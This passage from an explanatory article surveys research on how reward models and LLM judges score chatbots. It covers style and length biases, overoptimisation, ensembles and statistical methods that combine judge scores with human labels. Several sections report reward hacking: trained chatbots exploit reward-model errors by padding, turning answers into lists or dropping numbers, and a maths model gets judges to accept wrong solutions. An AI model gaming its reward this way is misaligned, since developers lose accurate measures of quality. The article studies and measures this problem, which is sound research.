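A high Δsₘ means that model m assigns the answer an unusually high probability compared with the other models. The researchers calculated Δsₘ for 4,800 answers from 24 chatbots and compared it with the reward scores. The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5 7B's output, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. DeBERTa gave lower scores to text that resembled Gemma 2 9B's output (−0.23).

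This experiment didn't edit any answers, so it can't separate style from quality. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5 7B's may be better than those that resemble a weaker model's. The researchers also pooled answers to different prompts, so some of the correlation may come from the prompts. The reward models didn't consistently favour the model they came from, either. Scores from the eight-billion-parameter Skywork model that started from Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with that model's style and 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B's. A stronger test would have a language model reword one answer in several chatbots' styles and have people check that the content stayed the same.

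### Values from the base model

A reward model keeps some of what it learned as a language model, even after preference training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had each model score every word or word piece in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

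Christian and colleagues tested reward models using psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success", and communion, such as "friends". Over 27 positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed over 27 questions about the worst thing. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

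The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 or more pairs from another collection. Even that may not always be enough, since a gap remained after 100,000 pairs between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two families. A gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though both used a training method designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

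These questions have no correct answer, so the result doesn't show that either family is wrong. One-word answers are also unlike normal chatbot output. But the scores evidently reflect preferences that did not come from the annotators. A developer whose chatbots give advice on careers or relationships could score the answers with reward models from two families and read the answers on which the models disagree.

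### Does the score move when it should?

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass every test for bias. A valid measure must also respond when an edit changes the quality that it is supposed to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both properties:

S = the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that should not matter

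R = the share of verdicts that change after an edit that should matter.

The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Changing the format, level of formality or order of clauses should not affect the verdict, but extending a result from one river basin to all basins or deleting "may" should. Three people checked the direction of every edit without knowing its purpose. The judges averaged an S of 0.945 but an R of only 0.319. They detected 38% of the edits that made a claim cover more cases and 26% of those that made it sound more certain. They detected hedge removals least often, at 21%.

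All seven judges were general language models with a prompt, so the figures don't apply to trained reward models. S is high partly because the researchers chose a cutoff for each judge's grades that kept S at 0.90 or more, so the main finding is the low R at that cutoff. S also doesn't cover length, because the researchers dropped the padding edits when annotators couldn't agree on whether padding left a claim unchanged.

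The same method would work for a reward model. Its scores change slightly after almost any edit, so a developer would compare how much they change after harmless edits and after harmful ones. The developer first has to decide which edits are harmless, and that depends on the context. Removing "I'm not entirely sure" from a quiz answer mostly changes its tone, but removing "may" from a medical summary can make a sentence false.

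### Adjusting for length

If two trial versions write answers of similar length, format and tone, any bonus for these features largely cancels in each improvement, and no correction is necessary. When they differ, the developer can adjust the result statistically. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, does this for win rates from an LLM judge. It estimates what the win rate would be if the two chatbots' answers were equally long. A simple version for reward scores fits

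dᵢ = α + β × (length of X's answer − length of Y's answer) + error,

where dᵢ is X's improvement over Y on prompt i. The fitted α is the expected improvement when the two answers have the same length.

Using regression to adjust for length can remove real differences in quality. Suppose that on half the prompts, X adds a useful 100-word step that Y leaves out, and the reward model rightly scores X one point higher. On the other half, the answers are identical. X scores 0.5 points higher on average, but the regression gives a slope of 0.01 points per word and an intercept α of zero, so X appears no better than Y. The regression would give the same result if the 100 words were padding and the reward model had wrongly added a point for them, because the lengths and scores would be the same. Zero would be correct only in that second case.

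The developer can estimate how much length alone raises the score by padding some of Y's answers with 100 words that add no content and scoring them again. If the scores rise by 0.2 points, the developer subtracts 0.2 from the score of each of X's longer answers, which leaves a mean improvement of 0.4. Padding can raise scores on some prompts and lower them on others, so the test should use the same kind of prompt as the comparison.

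Fein and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested a published correction that fits one relationship between length and score for all prompts (Huang and others, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, 2025). Across answers to many prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation did not shrink, averaging 0.10 before and 0.12 after. In a separate test with mathematics problems, each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions. The correction lowered the average share of correct choices from 62.1% to 61.2%, and from 71.5% to 67.9% for the Allen Institute model.

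### Matched pairs

Another approach is to compare only answers that match on the feature. To control for length, for example, an evaluator keeps only the prompts on which the two chatbots' answers have similar lengths. This avoids assumptions about how length affects the score, but it discards the prompts on which one chatbot wrote more because there was more to say.

Loose matching can also reverse a bias. RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers so that a reward model could not succeed by choosing the longer one. Chen and colleagues found that the preferred answer is the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer beats chance. Developers who chose their training methods by RewardBench scores may have contributed to the newer models' bias against long answers. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, instead includes every pair at three levels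 of style. A program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the preferred answer 54.7% of the time on RM-Bench, compared with 62.4% on RewardBench.

### Changing the reward model

Fein and colleagues propose removing the feature from inside the network. They take the network's internal state h for many padded answers and for their concise versions, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents padding. Before calculating the score, they replace h with

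h′ = h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. For the Allen Institute model, accuracy with padded correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while accuracy with concise ones barely changed. DeBERTa's accuracy with padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that it had been relying on length. On RewardBench 2, the correction lowered the five models' average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction for hedging removed nearly all of the penalty.

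The correction failed for sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it reduced how often the Allen Institute model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, from 50.0% to 36.2%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted the user's right answer when its own was wrong, from 82.6% to 37.2%. A user's opinion is often good evidence, and the network seems to represent useful and harmful agreement in much the same way.

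Debiased training tries to teach a reward model, through examples, to distinguish quality from other tempting features. Zhou and colleagues took ordinary preference pairs and added bad answers that contained subtle errors but had a tempting feature, such as great length or a confident tone. They trained the reward model to score the good answer above all the bad ones. For a model that started from Qwen2.5 7B, the JudgeBiasBench edits reversed 33.3% of correct choices after ordinary training and 12.2% after debiased training. Accuracy stayed about the same on RewardBench but fell from 60.9% to 58.3% on the harder JudgeBench.

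The new model may have learned the opposite shortcut, treating the extra features as a sign of a bad answer, since only bad answers received them in training. It was right on 75.5% of the original pairs and 80.5% of the edited ones, in which the worse answer has a feature that tends to raise scores. An unbiased model should do about equally well on both, and all seven public reward models did worse on the edited pairs. The benchmark would not reveal this shortcut because it never gives the feature to the better answer. A developer can check for it by adding the features to better answers as well.

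These methods require someone to name the feature in advance. Yang and colleagues try to avoid that by splitting the network's internal state into two parts and calculating the score from only one of them. A second scorer tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training pushes the network to make that impossible. They report that the resulting scores depend less on length and sycophancy, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Length helps predict preferences in the training data, so training pushes it out of the unused part and possibly into the part that determines the score. A limit on how much information the scoring part can hold works against this, but it doesn't target length specifically. Preference labels alone don't show whether people chose an answer for its length or for the content the extra words added.

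## Can the scores be trusted when a model was trained to raise them?

A reward model's errors matter more when a developer has already used it to build one of the chatbots being compared. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three such uses: picking the best of several answers, filtering training data, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers also use scores to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training. All four uses favour high-scoring answers, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

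### The best of sixteen answers

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and the two vary independently, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. Suppose also that a chatbot writes 16 answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.

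A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the part that is quality. When both averages are zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Here the fraction is one half, so quality rises by only 1.25. The other 1.25 points are error.

This reward model is quite useful for selecting answers. It picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time, and selecting with it achieves 71% of the quality gain that perfect scores would bring. But if the developer also uses its scores to report the gain, they overstate it. The selected answer scores higher than another random answer from the same chatbot 94% of the time, but is better only about 83% of the time.

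With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the score gain would be 4.6 and the quality gain 2.3. Normally distributed errors exaggerate the improvement but never reverse it, though rare, large errors can. Suppose that one answer in a hundred also contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality. With 16 answers per prompt, selection still raises quality by 1.07, because most sets contain no such answer. With 100 answers, 63% of sets contain at least one, and one is nearly always selected. The average score gain rises from 3.5 to 7.8 points, while the quality gain falls to 0.77.

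*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a more general result. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If errors are independent of quality and have light tails, meaning extreme errors are very rare, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality keeps rising as scores rise. With heavy tails, extreme scores can come almost entirely from error, and penalizing the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Sampling ordinary answers is a poor way to find such errors, so the researchers also searched directly for strings of tokens with very high scores.

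### Higher scores, worse answers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives an early demonstration with real people. The OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train several models to write summaries that a reward model would score highly. They penalized each model for its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its answer probabilities had moved, and varied the strength of this penalty. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with ones that people had written.

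The labelers liked the summaries more after light optimisation against the reward model. As optimisation increased further, they liked the summaries less and less while the reward model predicted further improvement, an effect called overoptimisation. Eventually the model's predictions correlated negatively with the labelers' preferences. ROUGE, the older word-overlap metric, was a much worse target. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level. Moderate optimisation against a reward model worked well. People preferred the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to copy human summaries.

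Measuring the whole curve with human labels would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues put a model in the place of people. This "gold" reward model, with six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a chatbot against each proxy. The gold model then scored the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

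- best of n answers: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root, so 16 answers give d = 1.35. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain would be 0.99 with 16 answers, peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, and then decline.

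The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. β was smaller for larger proxies. More preference data generally helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the original model.

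Gao and colleagues suggest that α reflects random error like that in the best-of-16 case, and that β mostly reflects errors on unfamiliar answers. For example, a preference for longer answers may do little harm at ordinary lengths but also reward answers so long that the extra text no longer helps. Their experiment leaves out human labelling errors, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

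In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and measured how much additional preference data helps. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each further gain takes several times as much data. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, slightly more than log M (99.0%) and far more than a straight line in M (57.1%).

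Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many independent normal draws with the help of imperfect comparisons, much like the best-of-16 case. The quality gain can be at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL divergence and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the chatbot further from the original can't raise this limit, though its scores may keep rising.

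Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates followed the curve Gao and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning, and correcting for length during training didn't remove the decline.

### A second reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested for overoptimisation with two reward models. The researchers split their human preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained chatbots to raise the first model's scores and used the second only for measurement. The two sets of scores rose together for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward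 model gave the chatbots higher average scores than the second did. Larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimisation than small ones.

In the best-of-16 case, a second reward model whose errors are independent of the first model's would give an average gain of 1.25, the true figure. If its errors have the same variance as the first model's and a correlation of ρ with them, it would give 1.25 × (1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.5, that is 1.87, so half of the first model's exaggeration remains.

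Bai and colleagues warned that their two reward models might share failures. Reward models trained on the same pairs learn the same labelling mistakes, and those built from the same language model also inherit its preferences, as the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models did. Training each model on a separate half of the data removes neither the shared starting point nor the labellers' habits. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Both halves of the data would train a reward model to score such links highly, so the second model would also score a false improvement as a real one.

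Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how starting from the same pretrained model affects reward models. They pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each version. At the largest model size, all 25 reward models were about 71% accurate on ordinary pairs of summaries. Each reward model then picked the summary it rated highest out of 64, and the others scored its choices.

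| Scorer | Average score of a random summary | Average score of the best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that picked it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Others from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Others from different pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when the scorer came from a different pretraining run. Even 1.68 is probably too high, because all the scorers learned from the same human preferences.

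Fresh labels help more directly. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models about once a week on comparisons of answers from the latest chatbots. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred a chatbot whose reward model had learned partly from such comparisons. Meta repeatedly retrained its reward models for the same purpose during the Llama 2 project. In both projects, picking the better answer got harder as the chatbots improved. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was right on 74% of pairs from the earliest chatbots but only 67% of pairs from the latest.

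### Do ensembles solve it?

A developer can also combine several reward models into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores, so that a chatbot gains less from exploiting one model's mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported good results using synthetic labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found that ensembles helped less.

The chatbots were trained against either a single reward model or the average of five, with different KL penalties. A weaker penalty allows more optimisation. The table shows results for the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters. A much larger reward model scored the chatbots' answers.

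| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.3 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.64 | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five from one pretraining run | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 0.68 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Different pretraining runs delayed and greatly reduced the decline, but didn't prevent it. The larger reward model had also learned from the same preference data. When a general language model was the judge instead, the measured overoptimisation was greater.

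All members of an ensemble shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After the chatbot was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble scored general quality. When it scored factual accuracy, they became shorter and lost many of their numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that adding members doesn't fix shared errors because averaging removes only independent ones. As the ensemble grows, its score approaches the true reward plus any bias its members share.

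Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading LLM judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. The standard formula for m judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is

effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Two effective votes from nine judges imply a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.3 effective votes.

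### Changing the judge after training

Several papers from October 2026 scored the same trained models with an outside evaluator. They used LLM judges, but a developer can apply the same test to a reward model. *Judging the Judges* (not the 2024 paper with that title) trained chatbots on medical questions using various judges, then had two evaluators grade the chatbots' saved answers to 3,931 prompts.

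| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |

GPT-4o mini scored the chatbots trained with DeepSeek and with GPT-4o almost equally, but GLM, a model from another company, scored them nearly five points apart. GPT-4o mini had apparently overrated the chatbot trained with GPT-4o, the larger version of itself. With GLM as the judge, the ensemble-trained chatbot stayed first and lost less than a point, although GPT-4o mini was one of its training judges.

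The gains held up in two other cases. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats a rise in the training score as uninformative, because training guarantees it, but two judges from other model families confirmed the improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes improving an agent's written instructions instead of its weights. On 12 new tasks, an outside judge measured a gain of 0.129, while a judge from the same family as the one used during optimisation measured 0.069. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that the original judge's scores were inflated.

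Tasks with known answers allow a stricter test. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), researchers rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model whenever an LLM judge accepted its solution to a maths problem, and its accuracy on new problems stayed flat. Rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the model could have improved. Even the strongest judge came to accept about half of the wrong solutions, including one that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

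### When the judge is part of the system

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have examined what happens when a whole field builds its systems with the judge that ranks them. Clarke and Dietz (2024) simulated this in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, using search systems from TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign. They re-sorted every system's results with Umbrela, which uses an LLM to judge whether a document is relevant to a query.

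People judged the re-sorted results to be better. But when Umbrela also evaluated them, its ranking of the systems had a Kendall's τ of only 0.63 with the human ranking. It also inflated the scores: people gave only 0.68 to 0.72 out of 1 to systems that it rated far higher. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) notes that Umbrela had ranked the original systems much as people did. That earlier success didn't show that it could rank systems that used it.

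Dietz argued in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026) that a judge's scores can gradually lose their value across a whole field. Researchers first show that the judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems because it improves them, and leaderboard rank increasingly depends on access to the judge's preferences. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-search method. BM25 would then get a perfect score regardless of how good it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites an acknowledgement that parts of Microsoft's Bing search engine are retrained on labels from language models, so the concern isn't hypothetical. A public reward model that many developers use for training could lose its value as a judge in the same way.

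One reply is that systems built with a judge really are better. Dietz agrees, but objects to using the same judge to measure how much better. Another reply is to use ensembles, hidden labels or varied prompts. Dietz answers that developers can build any of these into their systems too, and the University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* adds that judges from different families still learn from much of the same text. This is convincing for public judges but less so for a private reward model that outsiders cannot query, although developers could still slowly learn its preferences from repeated leaderboard results. Some researchers also see value in the overlap between ranking models and judges. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) turns ranking models into judges and finds that most lessons from ranking carry over, while acknowledging the risk of circularity.

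Dietz proposes collecting new human judgements of the current systems in every evaluation cycle, since developers can't build human judgement into a system in the same way. That reason holds only partly for chatbots, because a reward model also learns the voters' oversights. New votes would reveal the reward model's own mistakes but not the oversights it learned from voters.

### Reading an improvement distribution

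If a developer trained chatbot X with a reward model and then uses the same reward model to measure its improvements, the distribution of those improvements mainly shows that the training raised the scores. Its mean and win rate are likely to be too high, and the bootstrap interval doesn't account for this error. If the baseline was trained with the same reward model to a similar degree, some of the exaggeration may cancel, but otherwise the comparison favours X.

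Filtering has a similar effect. A chatbot that learns from high-scoring answers also learns whatever the reward model overrates in them. Choosing a checkpoint applies less selection pressure, because the developer picks from a few models rather than thousands of answers, but the checkpoints also differ less in quality. Suppose the true average scores of twelve checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the reward model's bias towards each checkpoint has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. By Gao and colleagues' formula, only a fifth of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint is real (0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²)).

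The developer can score the answers again with a second discriminator that has a different base model and learned from different people's labels. This discriminator must not be used in training or in choosing the checkpoint, because that would favour answers that exploit its errors too. The two discriminators may use different scales, so a smaller gain on the second doesn't prove that the chatbot is exploiting the first. To account for this, the developer can score several of the original chatbot's answers to each prompt with both discriminators and measure how much the second score usually rises when the first rises by one point. If the trained chatbot's second score rises much less than this predicts, the chatbot has probably learned to exploit new errors in the first discriminator.

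Scoring every checkpoint with both discriminators shows when this begins. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tracks creative-writing models this way, using one evaluator for training and another for reference. If the training score keeps rising after the second score levels off, the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice. But if the second discriminator has the same blind spot, its score would rise too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends testing a panel of judges on the quality of the finished work, not only on whether its members agree.

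Some checks need no discriminator. The developer can count lists, words and web links before and after training, since a jump in lists like the one from 8% to 50% is easy to see. The developer can also test the model on questions with known answers to see whether accuracy rose along with the score. It is also worth reading the answers whose scores rose most, because rare, large errors would appear there first.

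People should also compare some of X's new answers with the baseline's. Labels collected before the training can't replace these comparisons, because they don't cover the answers that X learned to write to score higher.

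## How can discriminator scores be combined with human judgements?

A few hundred human comparisons of new answers give an unbiased estimate of the win rate, but with a wide margin of error. A discriminator can score thousands of answers, which narrows the margin, but its estimate may be biased. A developer who has both can use the scores to make the human estimate somewhat more precise without adding the discriminator's bias.

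### Adjusting a random sample

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, do this with control variates, an old technique from computer simulation. Suppose chatbots X and Y have answered the same 2,000 prompts. The developer scores every answer and converts each score difference into a probability that X's answer wins, σ(r_X − r_Y). People then compare the answers to 400 of the prompts, picked at random. The estimate of X's win rate is

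H − α(D_labelled − D_all),

where H is the human win rate on the 400 labelled prompts, D_labelled is the discriminator's average probability on the same 400, D_all is its average on all 2,000, and α is a weight.

Suppose people prefer X on 54% of the labelled prompts, while the discriminator gives X an average of 64% on those prompts and 62% on all 2,000. With α = 0.8, the estimate is 54 − 0.8 × (64 − 62) = 52.4%. The discriminator puts X about ten points too high, but that error appears in both averages and cancels. The remaining two-point difference suggests that the 400 labelled prompts happened to suit X a little better than the full set does.

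The method works with any discriminator because the labelled prompts are a random sample. D_labelled and D_all have the same expected value, so the correction averages zero over repeated samples, whatever the value of α. This holds even if the developer trained X to raise this discriminator's scores, since the training inflates the scores of labelled and unlabelled answers alike. In practice the developer has to estimate α from the same 400 labels, which introduces a slight bias, though Zhou, Song and Zanette found it negligible in their tests. A more serious bias can arise if the discriminator was trained on those 400 labels, because it would then fit the labelled prompts better than the rest.

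### Where the saving comes from

Let z be the human label for one prompt, ẑ the discriminator's probability, and μ the average of ẑ over all prompts. The adjusted label is z − α(ẑ − μ), and its variance is

Var(z) − 2α Cov(z, ẑ) + α² Var(ẑ).

This is smallest when α = Cov(z, ẑ) / Var(ẑ). Putting that value back in gives

Var(z) − Cov(z, ẑ)² / Var(ẑ) = (1 − ρ²) Var(z),

where ρ is the correlation between z and ẑ. The developer therefore needs a share ρ² fewer human labels for the same precision. A saving of 24.8% lets 752 human labels do the work of 1,000. Some papers express the same gain as a 33% larger effective sample (1,000 / 752 = 1.33), which sounds more impressive.

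The derivation treats μ as known exactly. If people label a share f of the prompts, a variance formula in Dorner and colleagues' paper implies that the reduction in variance shrinks to (1 − f)ρ². In the example, f is 0.2, so if ρ is 0.4, the variance falls by 12.8% and the margin of error falls from 4.9 points to 4.6.

### How much labelling it saves

Zhou, Song and Zanette measured ρ² on about 33,000 public human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 models, and about 3,400 from MT-Bench, covering six. They calculated ρ² separately for each pair of models with at least 100 labels, then averaged the results.

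| Discriminator | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| Skywork 8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 (LLM judge) | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| GRM 2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork 8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Without further training, an eight-billion-parameter reward model saved as many labels on Arena as GPT-4 did. For the last two rows, the researchers trained the reward models further on human comparisons from the same collection, leaving out every comparison that involved either of the two models under test. The gain from this training was larger on Arena, perhaps because Arena had about ten times as many comparisons to learn from. All the figures are probably slightly too high, because a squared correlation calculated from 100 labels overestimates the true value by up to about one point on average.

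The researchers also drew small sets of labels 1,000 times for each pair of models and compared the estimates with the win rate over all the human votes. The actual reduction in the number of human labels needed matched ρ² almost exactly. Using the discriminator alone left a large error, even with GPT-4 or the fine-tuned Skywork model, so its scores could not replace human labels, but they did make the estimates from those labels more precise.

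### Why the savings are small

Suppose people prefer each of the two models' answers equally often, with no ties. Suppose also that the discriminator picks a winner on every prompt and is equally likely to be wrong whichever model people prefer. If its pick matches the human preference on a share *a* of prompts, then the correlation between the two is ρ = 2*a* − 1.

| Agreement with people | ρ | Labels saved |
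|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% |
| 68% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 81% |

In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 made the same choice as people in 68.34% of comparisons, so newer judges are not necessarily much further down this table. Disagreement among people also limits the saving. If, on every prompt, 70% of people prefer the same answer, even a discriminator that always picks that answer saves only 16% of the labels. A small saving is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator is bad.

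The discriminator also has to predict on which prompts X wins, because knowing only which model is better overall doesn't reduce the number of human judgements needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can agree with people at any rate from 50% up to just below 100%, and have exactly the right average, without reducing that number. For example, suppose people prefer X on 95% of prompts, and a judge also chooses X on 95% of prompts but picks those prompts at random. It agrees with people about 90% of the time, yet its choices are uncorrelated with theirs.

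### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians now often call this kind of method prediction-powered inference. The original version fixes α at 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its exact variance when every verdict is a win or a loss. With unlimited scored prompts and k human labels, it is

(share of disagreements − bias²) / k,

where the bias is the difference between the judge's win rate and the human one. The variance from human labels alone is w(1 − w)/k, where w is the win rate, so it is 0.25/k for evenly matched models. An unbiased judge therefore has to disagree with people on fewer than 25% of prompts to be of any help. At GPT-5.2's rate of about 32%, the original version would have 27% *more* variance than the human labels alone. Choosing α from the data avoids this, because α approaches zero when the scores carry no information.

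A single weight can only scale all the probabilities by the same factor. If a reward model gives probabilities of 90% and 99% to two groups of answers that both win 75% of the time, the developer needs a more flexible correction. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend isotonic regression, which uses the human labels to fit a curve that never falls as the score rises. They prove that in large samples no other transformation that preserves the order of the scores gives a lower variance. A flexible curve can fit noise when there are few labels, so the single weight is a reasonable default for a few hundred labels.

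Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, extend the idea from one win rate to a whole leaderboard. They fit Bradley-Terry ratings by minimizing

(average loss on human votes) − λ(average loss on the judge's votes for the same pairs) + λ(average loss on the judge's votes for unlabelled pairs).

The weight λ serves the same purpose as α, and the last two terms cancel on average if the labelled pairs are a random sample. On 16,000 Arena comparisons of 20 models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the effective sample size was 20% to 25% larger than with human votes alone. Across several judges, the increase ranged from 20% to 35%, which is equivalent to needing 17% to 26% fewer human labels. The terms are no longer guaranteed to cancel if developers choose which pairs to label by convenience, for example by sending people only the short answers.

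Arena-style sites may also want to choose the next pair of models based on the votes so far. Pairs that seldom come up then need extra weight, which makes the estimate noisier. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by giving the judge a separate weight for each pair, which can be small where the judge is inaccurate. With large samples, the total variance of the ratings is no higher than it would be without the judge.

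### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that under certain conditions no method of this kind can do better than doubling the number of human labels. The conditions are stricter than the paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", suggests:

- The true score and the judge's score for each answer are both either 0 or 1.
- The developer has independent random draws with both scores, and further independent draws with only the judge's score.
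- The estimator is unbiased and treats the two scores as black boxes, without modelling how they depend on the prompt.
- The judge agrees with the true scores at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's own average score.

The first three conditions make the weighted form of prediction-powered inference the best possible estimator, with a gain of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). The fourth implies that ρ² is at most 0.5, which limits the gain to a factor of two. For judges that give probabilities, the paper proves this limit only for that estimator, and only if the judge's average agreement after recalibration is no higher than the model's score.

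On a test with right and wrong answers, the fourth condition roughly means that the judge is no better than the model. In a comparison between two chatbots, the model's score is its win rate. If X wins 52% of the time and the discriminator agrees with people on 68% of prompts, the condition fails, so the theorem doesn't limit the saving. The discriminator would still save only about 13% of the human labels, because its judgements correlate weakly with people's. To save half the labels for evenly matched chatbots, it would have to agree with individual people about 85% of the time.

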